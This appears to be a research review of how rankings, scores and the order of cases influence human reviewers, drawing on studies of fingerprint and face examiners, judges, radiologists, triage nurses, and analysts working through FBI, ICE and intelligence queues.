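Shuffling also raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (p = 0.004). It lowered the true match's average score from about 2,940 to 1,540 and usually would have moved the match down the list too. The extra misses therefore suggest that examiners used information from the computer, but they don't show whether it was the score, the position or both.

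Dror and Wertheim widened the gaps between scores in some lists, which had no reliable effect on misses (p = 0.19). The report's abstract overstates this result by saying that scores did not affect the examiners. Widening the gaps tests whether the spread of scores matters, which is not quite the same as giving one print a high or low score. In the experiment that varied both position and scores, examiners spent more time on candidates with higher scores. Score accounted for only a tiny share of the variation in comparison times (less than 1%), but position had no detectable effect.

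Rank affected time in the first experiment, but in the later one, scores had an effect instead. The report's conclusion that rank matters more than scores depends on which experiment one trusts.

Scores can also contain information that ranks don't. *Next Generation Identification system* reports that, in tests of the FBI's fingerprint search, the gap between the first and second scores was the best sign that the top candidate was the true match.

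### Choosing among eight faces

Face recognition systems also return candidate lists. Passport officers use these lists to check whether an applicant already has a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people do this with real Australian passport photographs. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph above eight similar faces the software had picked from more than a million. In half of the trials, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find it or say that it was not there.

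In one experiment, 36 students answered correctly only 45% of the time for adult applicants and 39% for children. The researchers then compared 48 untrained people with two groups of passport staff, allowing 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained participants | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

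The officers did no better than the untrained participants, although they checked about 60 candidate lists a day in their jobs. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. The specialists wrongly answered "not there" as often as the others, but they chose the wrong face less often. Within each group of staff, accuracy had no clear link to years of service.

None of this tests the effect of rank, because White and colleagues put the eight faces in random positions and did not show the software's ranking. Their results show how uncertain these judgements are even when all the candidates are in view, so a ranking or a score could easily sway the decision. They also show that doing a task every day is not enough to make someone good at it, perhaps because officers rarely find out when they were wrong.

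### One face at a time

Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, studied whether organizations could get better results by choosing people who do well on face tests. The "specialists" were students rather than professionals, and 114 of them took a four-candidate version of the passport task twice, a week apart. Much like the fingerprint examiners, they had to judge every item, comparing each face with the applicant separately and rating how likely it was to match. They could change their ratings at the end.

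Students who scored well above average on the first day's tests got 77.9% of the answers right a week later, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Averaging several people's ratings helped more. Accuracy was measured as the probability that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging raised it from 0.873 for one unselected person to 0.941 for three, and to 0.963 for three high scorers.

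Balsdon and colleagues showed the candidates in random order, without scores, so they did not test rank either. The students did much better than those in the earlier passport study, but they had half as many candidates and no time limit, so the improvement may not come from judging faces one at a time. If a ranking does influence people, averaging their judgements would probably help only if they saw the candidates in different orders, because three people with the same list could all lean towards the same face.

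### Scores, criminal records and strangers' faces

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested two kinds of misleading information on 149 American adults who were not recruited as experts. Each person compared a suspect in a security-camera image with three candidates and could choose one or none. All three were presumably innocent, so choosing any of them was wrong.

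In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In another, one candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and the last column covers only people who chose a candidate.

| Information shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
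|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People thought a face looked more like the suspect when it had a high score, but they chose it no more often. The criminal record changed ratings only slightly but made people about twice as likely to choose the face. A cue can therefore affect how similar two faces seem without affecting the final decision, so a study that measures only similarity ratings or only decisions may miss a cue's effect.

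The score task also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of rank, because the candidate with 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect the order. Being first with the highest score gave a face no detectable advantage when people made their choice, but with only 110 choices, the task could have missed an advantage of several percentage points.

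The contrast between scores and criminal records is less certain, because the score task used white faces and the criminal-record task used Black faces. Most participants also did badly on a memory check, with only 21 of the 149 making fewer than two mistakes on six statements.

In the fingerprint study, examiners identified the true match 73.8% of the time when it was at the top of the list and 71.4% of the time when it was lower down. The link with rank was clearer for false matches, but there the effects of rank and similarity were hard to separate. Stewart and Kukucka therefore overstate the evidence when they describe the study as showing that examiners more often declared a match when a print was at the top, whether or not it was a true match.

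The table shows what each experiment varied.

| Experiment | Rank | Displayed score | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dror and Wertheim, position | Varied for the true match | Not varied separately | None |
| Dror and Wertheim, scores | Varied by shuffling, together with scores | Spread varied | None |
| Dror and Wertheim, both | Varied | Spread varied | None |
| White and colleagues | Random positions, effect not tested | None | Age of the applicant |
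| Balsdon and colleagues | Random order, effect not tested | None | None |
| Stewart and Kukucka, scores | Tied to the score | Varied | None |
| Stewart and Kukucka, biographies | Fixed | None | Biography varied |

### Whether to hide the ranking

Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police were considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates before examiners see them. They worry that if 95% of matches are at rank 1, examiners will pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. They say the idea needs more research.

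Shuffling a list adds no comparisons when examiners have to judge every item. But some police forces let examiners stop once they find a match. If the match would have been first in a list of ten, an examiner with a shuffled list would need 5.5 comparisons on average to find it, instead of one.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which examiners record their decision before seeing the scores. They could then change their minds, but would have to document the change. This would keep the information in the scores and make its influence visible, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent bias.

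According to *Next Generation Identification system*, the FBI's computer search has become accurate enough that examiners now compare fewer candidates per search. Examiners therefore miss any true match that falls below the new cut-off.

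## How do earlier cases affect judgement of the next one?

People judge a case partly by the cases they have just seen, but most of the effects are small and not all in the same direction. American asylum judges were slightly less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it to the previous applicant. Radiologists, by contrast, saw a shape as slightly more like the previous one than it really was.

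These effects matter for ranking because an item's rank determines what the reader has seen before reaching it. Someone who starts at the top of a queue sees the strong cases first and the weak ones last. But most of the evidence comes from people who judged cases in random or nearly random order.

### Expecting decisions to alternate

People who make up a series of coin flips usually switch between heads and tails too often. The same misunderstanding of chance produces the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) looked for this mistake in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

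A 2014 draft of the study describes a judge who thinks of cases as if they were drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose the urn holds ten cases, three of which deserve asylum. After granting one, the judge expects two of the remaining nine to be deserving, so the next case seems to have a 22% chance. After denying one, the judge expects three of the remaining nine to be deserving, a 33% chance. If each case is in fact independent of the last, the chance is 30% every time.

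The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence. In the model, favourable evidence that is informative half the time should raise the chance that an applicant deserves asylum from 30% to 65%. A judge who has just granted asylum puts the chance at 48%, and one who has just denied it puts it at 72%. If judges grant asylum whenever they put the chance above half, the same applicant will get it after a denial but not after a grant. The expectation matters more when the evidence is weaker.

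The researchers studied decisions by 357 judges in 45 immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges took them in order of arrival. In an experiment, loan officers in India each reviewed six old loan applications in random order. Tracking data showed exactly where each baseball pitch went, so the researchers could tell whether an umpire's call was right. The table shows how a favourable decision (asylum, a loan or a strike) changed the chance that the next decision would also be favourable.

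| Decision-makers | Decisions compared | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | All consecutive cases | −0.5 |
| Asylum judges, without the most extreme | Same day and same type of case | −3.3 |
| Asylum judges, without the most extreme | As above, after two grants instead of two denials | −5.5 |
| Loan officers, same pay for any approval | All | −8.1 |
| Loan officers, same pay for any approval | Officers with moderate approval rates | −22.5 |
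| Loan officers, more pay for correct decisions | All | −0.7 |
| Umpires | All consecutive pitches | −1.5 |
| Umpires | Pitches near the edge of the strike zone | −3.5 |
| Umpires | Obvious pitches | −0.2 |

The best evidence comes from the umpires, because the researchers could control for the quality of each pitch across about 900,000 consecutive calls. The bias was about fifteen times as large for doubtful pitches as for obvious ones, as the model predicts. It was also slightly stronger after obvious or correct calls, when umpires had nothing to make up for, so compensation for a harsh call is unlikely to explain it.

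Across all the judges' cases, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It grew as the researchers narrowed the comparison to situations where they expected more bias, so the larger figures apply to those situations and not to cases in general. The effect was smaller among experienced judges.

A 3.3-point effect changes few outcomes. If judges usually grant 30% of claims, they would grant 31.0% after a denial and 27.7% after a grant. The number of decisions that differ from what an unbiased judge would do is then

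0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.3 ≈ 1.4 in every 100

The large effect among loan officers needs more caution. It appeared when they were paid the same for approving a bad loan as a good one, and nothing for a rejection, so they had little reason to study the files. It nearly disappeared when pay depended on being right. Each set of six also contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan was less likely to be followed by another, and even a perfect judge would have alternated somewhat. Allowing for the quality of the current loan reduced the effect only from 8.1 points to 7.1, so the mix of loans doesn't explain most of it.

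### Contrast with the previous case

A strong case can also make the next one look weaker. Chen and colleagues cite a speed-dating study by Bhargava and Fisman in which people were more likely to reject someone if the person before had been very attractive. This contrast effect depends on how good the previous case was, whereas alternation depends on what the person decided about it. Someone who rejects two candidates in a row might still judge the next one more harshly if the second was nearly good enough.

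To test for contrast, Chen and colleagues held the previous decision constant and asked whether a better previous case made approval less likely. It didn't for loan officers, and asylum judges were, if anything, slightly more generous after a better case. But the researchers had to estimate the quality of asylum cases from applicants' characteristics, which surely miss much of what a judge hears. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they accept that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

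Contrast seems to affect how people judge documents. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Scholer and colleagues in which people rated later documents more highly if the first ones they saw were of low relevance. Such ratings are often the standard for testing search engines, so the order in which assessors see documents can affect which ranking appears best.

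*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* reports a similar effect in language models that judge several documents at once. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all excellent or all irrelevant, and ended with documents whose true relevance was 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers compared the scores that the same final documents received after each kind of opening. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models usually scored them lower after excellent documents. The larger Llama 2 model did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest ones it scored them higher. The abstract's claim that the effect appeared regardless of the model is therefore too strong.

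All four models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in current ones. An organization that uses a language model to score reports could test for the effect by submitting the same batch in several orders, or avoid it by having the model score each report separately.

### A pull toward the last thing seen

Perception can also err in the opposite direction, making the current case look more like the one before. Psychologists call this serial dependence. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, suggest that it is usually helpful. Objects rarely change from one moment to the next, so carrying over some of what we just saw smooths out blinks, shadows and other interruptions. Successive X-rays from different patients lack this continuity.

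The researchers recruited 15 radiologists at a conference, 13 of whom finished the experiment. On each trial, a blurred shape representing a tumour appeared for half a second on part of a real mammogram. The radiologist then adjusted a second shape until it matched the first. The shapes came from a circular series of 147, each slightly different from its neighbours.

On average, the radiologists' answers shifted about 13% of the way toward the previous shape. If that shape was ten steps away on the scale, the answer was about 1.3 steps too close to it. Students with no medical training showed almost the same shift, 14%, so expertise didn't protect the radiologists. As a check, the researchers tested whether the next shape, which nobody had seen yet, influenced the answers, and they detected no effect.

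The pull was small compared with the radiologists' average error of 9.2 steps. It occurred only when the two shapes were fairly similar and, for radiologists, appeared in nearby parts of the screen. It also faded after about ten seconds. It is therefore unlikely to cause problems for someone who spends several minutes on each written report, though it could affect someone who flicks through images or charts.

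Longer exposure may reverse the effect. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had looked at images of fatty breast tissue then saw an intermediate image as denser than it was. Radiologists look at real mammograms for longer than half a second, so it isn't clear which of the two biases would be stronger in a clinic.

### Does judgement get worse with fatigue?

In the best-known study of fatigue, Danziger and colleagues (2011) reported that Israeli judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break than at other times. They treated the order of cases as close to random and suggested that tired judges took the easy option of refusing. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, describe the debate that followed. Most critics argued that the effect was probably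 smaller than it looked. An unpublished study later found a similar but weaker effect, and other research on judges has found evidence for and against it.

Critics have also shown that the order of the parole cases wasn't random, and a simulation suggests that scheduling could explain part of the pattern. Suppose successful applications take ten minutes to hear and unsuccessful ones take five, with equal numbers of each. A judge who can roughly tell which cases will be long, and who wants to finish by lunch, won't start a long one with seven minutes left. The last case before the break is then always a short one that ends in refusal. The success rate falls from a half to zero at the end of the session even though the judge is as alert as before.

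Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They used records from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate from 0 to 4 how urgently callers need to see someone in person. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. Those finishing their shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the new arrivals. Calls went to whichever nurse was next, so both groups heard from the same mix of patients. The researchers also compared calls taken just before and just after a break.

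The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings as a precaution, and to rely more on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They settled these predictions and the analysis plan before they had access to the data.

| Comparison | Calls | Difference in urgency when more tired (95% interval) | Difference in odds of giving the usual rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
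| End of morning shift and start of afternoon shift | 9,648 | +0.07 points (0.00 to +0.14) | +7% (−6% to +20%) |
| Before and after a break | 3,794 | −0.06 points (−0.15 to +0.03) | −9% (−23% to +6%) |

Andersson and colleagues conclude that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the effects they predicted. That ratio overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers considered possible beforehand. Their statistical model allowed for differences of ten points or more on a scale that runs from 0 to 4, so any small effect would look like no effect. With more realistic assumptions about effect size, the shift comparison of urgency ratings would be roughly neutral. The intervals are a better guide, and they make an effect of the size the researchers were looking for (about 0.28 points) unlikely but leave room for a smaller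 one.

The study also shows how easily a change in the cases can be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The mix of calls probably changes during the day, since people with minor complaints can wait for a clinic to open while people with serious ones ring at night. These figures alone therefore don't show that tired nurses become more cautious.

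Studies of other professions have reported fatigue effects. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at an English screening centre. Readers called women back for more tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Since they called back only about one woman in 20 overall, this is presumably a relative difference, amounting to about one extra woman in 1,000. The difference doesn't show which decisions were better, because calling back fewer women can mean missing more cancers or raising fewer false alarms.

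Financial analysts may be more like people working through a queue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. However, the workload was not randomly assigned. Busy days may be the days when companies are hardest to predict, and analysts may leave the forecasts they care least about until last.

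### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely occurs. Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in 2005, and later researchers studied it in professionals. Manassi and colleagues list low prevalence among the known causes of error in radiology.

When targets are rare, people may stop searching each case sooner because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find, and so overlook a target. They may also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and so dismiss one they have seen.

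The demand for stronger evidence can be quite rational. Suppose each alert in a queue gives a certain amount of evidence of an attack. Harmless alerts average 0 and real attacks average 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If p is the share of alerts that are real attacks, an analyst who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should escalate an alert when its evidence exceeds

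1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

The table shows what follows as attacks become rarer.

| Share of alerts that are real attacks | Evidence needed to escalate | Real attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Mistakes per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% | 67 |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% | 34 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% | 6 |

When attacks are rarest, the analyst makes the fewest mistakes but misses half of the attacks. This policy is sensible only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold for alerts with a 1% chance of being real drops back to 1.50.

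Professionals seem to weigh misses and false alarms differently. Manassi and colleagues cite figures for mammography of 0.15% for false negatives and 9% for false positives. If both are shares of the women screened, readers raise about 60 false alarms for every cancer they miss. This suggests that they need much less evidence to flag a mammogram than someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible.

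### The order of evidence within a case

The order of evidence can also affect how people judge a single case. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, used the army's simulators to test officers who operated Patriot, an American air defence missile system. The officers had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile and whether to fire. Under certain conditions, the order in which they received the same information affected how they identified an aircraft and what action they took.

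In a talk titled *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman explains that people keep their first impression if they can explain the latest information away, and otherwise give the latest information more weight. He reports that this happens to experienced people working alone and in teams of two.

Suppose an aircraft flies along a route reserved for friendly traffic and then leaves it. An officer who already thinks it is friendly might assume that the pilot is avoiding bad weather. If the aircraft first appears off the route and then joins it, another officer might suspect an enemy trying to hide among friendly aircraft. The two officers could reach opposite conclusions from the same two facts because they learned them in a different order.

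A queue could have a similar effect by showing an alert's rank or severity before the evidence. An analyst may then explain away signs that a "critical" alert is harmless or that a "low" one is an attack. This is an extrapolation from air defence, since the officers in the simulator were not working from a ranked list.

### Radiologists who chose their own order

People who work from a queue don't always follow it. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who were supposed to take cases in order of arrival but could choose others. The radiologists tended to group similar cases and pick those they expected to finish quickly. They departed from the assigned order more often as they gained experience.

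Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists worked more slowly when they chose their own order, particularly when they picked the shortest cases first. Simply comparing days when they did and didn't choose would be misleading, because they may have done so when they were already having a slow day. The researchers therefore used the random assignment of cases to doctors' queues, which gave some doctors more opportunities to choose than others. According to Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, departing from the queue increased reading times by 13%, and keeping to it would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year.

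Grouping similar cases saved time when doctors didn't have to do the grouping themselves. When they did, the time they spent looking through the list and deciding apparently outweighed the time they saved. A machine that sorts a queue could therefore make people faster just by sparing them the choice. But the study measured speed, and a doctor who took longer may have made fewer mistakes.

### Strong cases first and weak cases last

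In a ranked queue, the earlier cases are usually stronger than the current one. The table shows which way each effect would then shift judgement of the current case, at two places in the list. These are inferences from studies of unranked cases.

| Effect | Just below a group of strong cases | Far down, among weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | Toward dismissal, after several escalations | Toward escalation, after many dismissals |
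| Contrast | Toward dismissal | Toward escalation, if the case is stronger than its neighbours |
| Pull toward the last case | Toward escalation | Toward dismissal |
| Fatigue | Little effect, if the reader started at the top | Toward whatever seems easiest or safest |
| Rarity | Little effect | Toward dismissal |

The biggest danger to an important case that the machine has wrongly ranked near the bottom is probably that important cases are rare there. Suppose half of the alerts near the top of the queue are real attacks, compared with 10% in the middle and 1% at the bottom. In the earlier example, the analyst would escalate an alert with evidence of 2.5 at the top or in the middle, where it exceeds the threshold, but would dismiss an alert with the same evidence at the bottom, where it doesn't.

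This meets the definition of position bias, but the analyst isn't being irrational, because a low rank is a good reason to expect a harmless alert if the ranking is reasonably accurate. However, the only alerts worth finding near the bottom of the list are those the machine ranked too low by mistake, and that is where the analyst needs the strongest evidence to correct it.

Contrast could make a real attack stand out among dozens of trivial alerts. For ordinary items, contrast is probably weaker in a sorted list than in a random one, because neighbouring items have similar scores and quality falls gradually.

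Analysts working through a ranked queue may hardly alternate their decisions. People expect a reversal when they think cases arrive in random order, and analysts know that a ranked queue isn't random. After twenty dismissals, they are more likely to conclude that the rest of the list is worthless than that an attack is due. Chen and colleagues discuss a related mistake, the hot-hand fallacy, in which people who are unsure of the underlying rate read too much into a streak and expect it to continue. In a ranked queue, a streak of dismissals is evidence about the cases that follow, but analysts may still make too much of it, and some will stop reading altogether.

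The evidence that fatigue affects judgement is too weak to predict the direction of the effect, which probably differs between jobs. Parole judges could play safe by refusing parole, whereas a nurse plays safe by sending the caller to a doctor. An analyst might escalate doubtful items to avoid blame, or dismiss them to clear the queue before going home.

When all readers start at the top, they always reach the lowest items when they are most tired and have just seen the longest run of harmless cases. In English breast screening, two people read each batch of mammograms, and in 2012 both normally read it in the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues asked whether giving them different orders would help, since any lapse by one reader would then fall on cases the other saw while fresh. Two analysts could likewise read the same block of alerts in different orders, with one starting at the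 bottom. But that analyst would spend the first part of the shift on the items least likely to matter, and an urgent alert near the top would have to wait for its second reading.

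## What is known about analysts who work through security and intelligence queues?

Analysts who search long lists under time pressure open few of the reports in them and miss important ones without knowing it. The clearest evidence comes from a study of eight American intelligence analysts, who opened about 9% of the reports on their final lists. The most informative reports appeared on those lists 43 times in all, but the analysts opened them only 14 times. The study did not test the effect of rank.

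American agencies also use software to score or sort tips from the public, though they have published little about how people then read them.

### Scored tips at the FBI

According to an undated Department of Justice inventory of AI tools, an algorithm scores the tips the FBI receives and puts the highest-scoring ones first in the queue for human review. The entry does not describe what happens to tips with low scores.

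In a 2023 version, the Department of Justice says the score estimates the probability that a tip has "lead value", for example because it involves a threat to life or deserves referral to another agency. The software works from the text of online tips and written summaries of calls. It also scores social media posts directed at the FBI, and reviewers receive only those that score above a threshold. The department mentions no such threshold for calls and online tips.

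The FBI continues to "have a human assess every tip", according to Jacqueline Maguire, a senior FBI official quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*.

In an internal email from September 2019, which FedScoop obtained, an FBI computer specialist described two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned that the algorithm would not catch everything. The specialist also expected the algorithm to save work by sparing staff "multiple reviews on junk tips". The email makes it less clear how much attention a low-scored tip gets. Perhaps it still gets one review instead of several, which would fit Maguire's statement. In that case, the score would reduce a tip's scrutiny through the FBI's procedure, even if the reader had no bias. The email dates from the system's introduction, and the procedure may have changed since.

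The model learned from FBI tip reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers dismissed a certain kind of tip too quickly, the model will probably score similar tips low. Keane and colleagues warned of a similar loop in search engines that learn from clicks.

The FBI has since added other AI tools to the process. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* quotes the bureau's director as saying AI transcribes calls, summarizes the threat and compares it with other open cases. Every tip also receives a lead value, so that the most threatening calls reach examiners first. If the score still depends on a summary of the call, a summary that leaves out a crucial detail could both lower the tip's rank and give the examiner a misleading first impression.

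The public inventories are an incomplete guide to the FBI's use of AI. Its chief AI officer said in August 2026 that the bureau had approved 139 uses of AI, compared with 50 in the inventory it posted in January (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). The Department of Justice acknowledges on the page for its 2024 list (*AI Inventory*) that it withheld some information because it was sensitive for law enforcement.

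### Urgent categories at ICE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses a language model to process tips that people submit online. According to the department's 2025 inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the tool produces a short summary that analysts can read before they review a tip's details. It also recommends some tips for urgent categories so that staff can find and act on them sooner.

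A category can affect how much attention a tip gets, much as a rank does. If staff deal with urgent tips first, all the others wait, and an analyst may expect little from them when opening them. The summary could also influence how closely the analyst reads the original.

The department classes the tool as "not high-impact". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), a high-impact tool is one whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The classification suggests that the department sees the tool as a way to organize work, while people make the important decisions. But the order in which people review tips can also matter when a tip concerns an immediate danger.

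### A model of the analyst's limited time

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study from the American research organization RAND, models how much such sorting helps an intelligence analyst. In the model, a system marks each incoming item as useful or not useful, and the analyst reviews a fixed percentage of the items.

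When the system marks a useless item as useful, the analyst wastes time reading it, which Ish and colleagues count as a loss. If the system marks a useful item as useless, the analyst may never read it. Ish and colleagues think it is difficult to put a defensible value on such a miss, so they instead calculate the risk of missing something that remains after the analyst has read for a given amount of time.

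They show that the most accurate system is not always the most useful, and that the best choice depends on how much the analyst can read. To illustrate both points with an invented example, suppose 1,000 reports arrive, of which 50 are useful. The analyst reads the marked reports first, in no particular order, and then the others if there is time. The table compares three settings of the system.

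| Reports marked useful | Truly useful reports among them | Share of all reports marked correctly | Useful reports found by reading 100 | Useful reports found by reading 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 96% | 27 | 32 |
| 100 | 35 | 92% | 35 | 38 |
| 300 | 45 | 74% | 15 | 45 |

An analyst who can read 100 reports does best when the system marks 100. If it marks only 40, the analyst finds the 25 useful ones among them, but the other 60 reports they read are unmarked, and few of those are useful. If it marks 300, the analyst can read only a third of them and finds a third of the 45 useful ones. An analyst who can read 300 reports does best when the system marks 300, even though that is the setting with the most mistakes. Ish and colleagues likewise find that, under most conditions, the system should mark exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

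Their model helps with planning, but a fixed percentage describes only how many items the analyst reviews, not how carefully. Suppose the analyst in the example reads 100 marked reports and recognizes every useful one in the first 50 but only half of the useful ones in the last 50. The analyst would then find about 26 useful reports instead of 35. A fixed percentage also doesn't allow for the analyst stopping early because the first few reports seem to answer the question.

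### Ten analysts and a rocket failure

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, observed how professional intelligence analysts decide what to read. One analyst had told them that he was given 24 hours to report everything he knew about another country's command structure. His search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day, so he could have scanned only a little over a third of the documents before the deadline.

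The researchers recreated this kind of problem using a public event, the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket blew up less than a minute after launch, destroying four Cluster scientific satellites. Software reused from the slower Ariane 4 had failed when a number became too large for it to handle. The researchers asked each analyst for a short briefing on when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were.

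Ten analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience took part. They came from different divisions of the same agency, and their managers had chosen them as among the best. Most knew something about a related subject, but none could answer the question fully without research. The researchers excluded two from the results because one investigated a different satellite failure and the other wouldn't work without a printer.

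The analysts searched about 2,000 news and trade reports by keyword. They could sort the results by date or by a relevance score, and saw only each report's date and title before opening it. About 60% of the reports contained information on the accident, 35% gave background and 5% were irrelevant. The researchers picked out nine as especially informative. Relevance to the topic was therefore a poor guide to which reports to read first.

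### Making the list shorter

All eight analysts began with a keyword search. If they thought the list of results was too long, they shortened it by adding search words, setting a date range or requiring words to appear close together. None of them broadened a search or started again from a different angle.

Adding search terms made the lists manageable but could exclude good reports. One analyst first searched for reports with words beginning "destr" or "explo", then also required a word beginning "fail". The narrower search would have missed a report that described the explosion in detail but never used "fail", "failed" or "failure".

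Some analysts said they should run new searches, but they didn't. Each new query erased the record of which reports they had opened and marked, and it undid their sorting and window layout. The analysts stayed with their lists, as the marginal value theorem would predict, but they opened few of the reports on them.

The table lists each analyst's results, ordered by how many reports they opened. The "best" reports are the nine the researchers had picked out.

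| Analyst | Minutes spent | Reports on final list | Reports opened | Best reports on list | Best reports opened | Inaccurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 28 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
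| 2 | 73 | 161 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Individual analysts opened between 4% and 23% of the list, so a model that assumes one fixed percentage would be wrong for most of them.

### Where the best reports went missing

If all eight analysts had opened all nine of the best reports, there would have been 72 openings. In 29 of those cases the report was not on the analyst's final list, and in another 29 it was on the list but the analyst didn't open it. The queries and the choices from the list therefore contributed equally to the misses. These figures are slightly uncertain because analyst 5 opened six of the best reports according to the article's text, but two according to its tables. Using the text's figure would change the split to 30 and 24.

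The titles and dates helped somewhat. The analysts opened the best reports 14 times, but would have done so only four or five times if they had picked the same number of reports at random from their lists. Titles could also mislead. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract with little information, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software", published four days later, was one of the nine best reports.

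Every one of the analysts overlooked some of the best reports. They had no way of knowing what they had missed, because the search results did not show what the query had left out. The lawyers in the STAIRS study had the same difficulty.

### One analyst who rejected the machine's order

A longer account of the same study, Patterson, Roth and Woods's *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (1999), describes analyst 9's work step by step. His first search returned 250 reports. He added the word "lost", which cut the list to 42, and then "rocket", which cut it to 29. None of the nine best reports was among those 29.

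The software listed the 29 reports by relevance score. A report on the satellite communication business in Japan came first. The analyst opened the third, which turned out to be about an accident in 1994. He was surprised that the software hadn't sorted the list by date, and changed the order himself.

The newest report, on the rocket's successful second launch, was now first. The software selected it automatically, and he glanced through it. He then picked an article from the day after the accident because of its title. The article was fourteenth by date and had been fifteenth by relevance. He read it carefully, took notes and decided he had enough for a briefing. In that briefing he wrongly blamed the accident on a mechanical problem.

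He had looked past the top of both lists, so rank did not decide everything he read. But he relied mainly on one early newspaper article and still made a mistake. The relevance scores were also poor, with an article on Japan at the top. An analyst might defer more to a ranking that was usually right.

Other analysts often sorted by date too. Analyst 5 did so because he wanted to start with a late report and work backwards. When people sort a list themselves, a high rank reflects a criterion they chose, such as recency. They may still give the top items more attention, but those items will differ from the ones a machine would have ranked highest.

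### Enough to answer the question

The analysts generally stopped when they thought they could answer every part of the question. Several reread the question and checked it against their notes. This resembles satisficing more than the stopping rules based on counting poor results.

The analysts were not simply running out of time. Sessions lasted three to four hours, including training and interviews, and the analysts spent between 24 and 96 minutes on the task. They treated it as a minor briefing, perhaps ten or fifteen minutes for a direct supervisor, and indicated that they would check more sources for an important one, so the study may reveal little about how they would prepare to brief a president.

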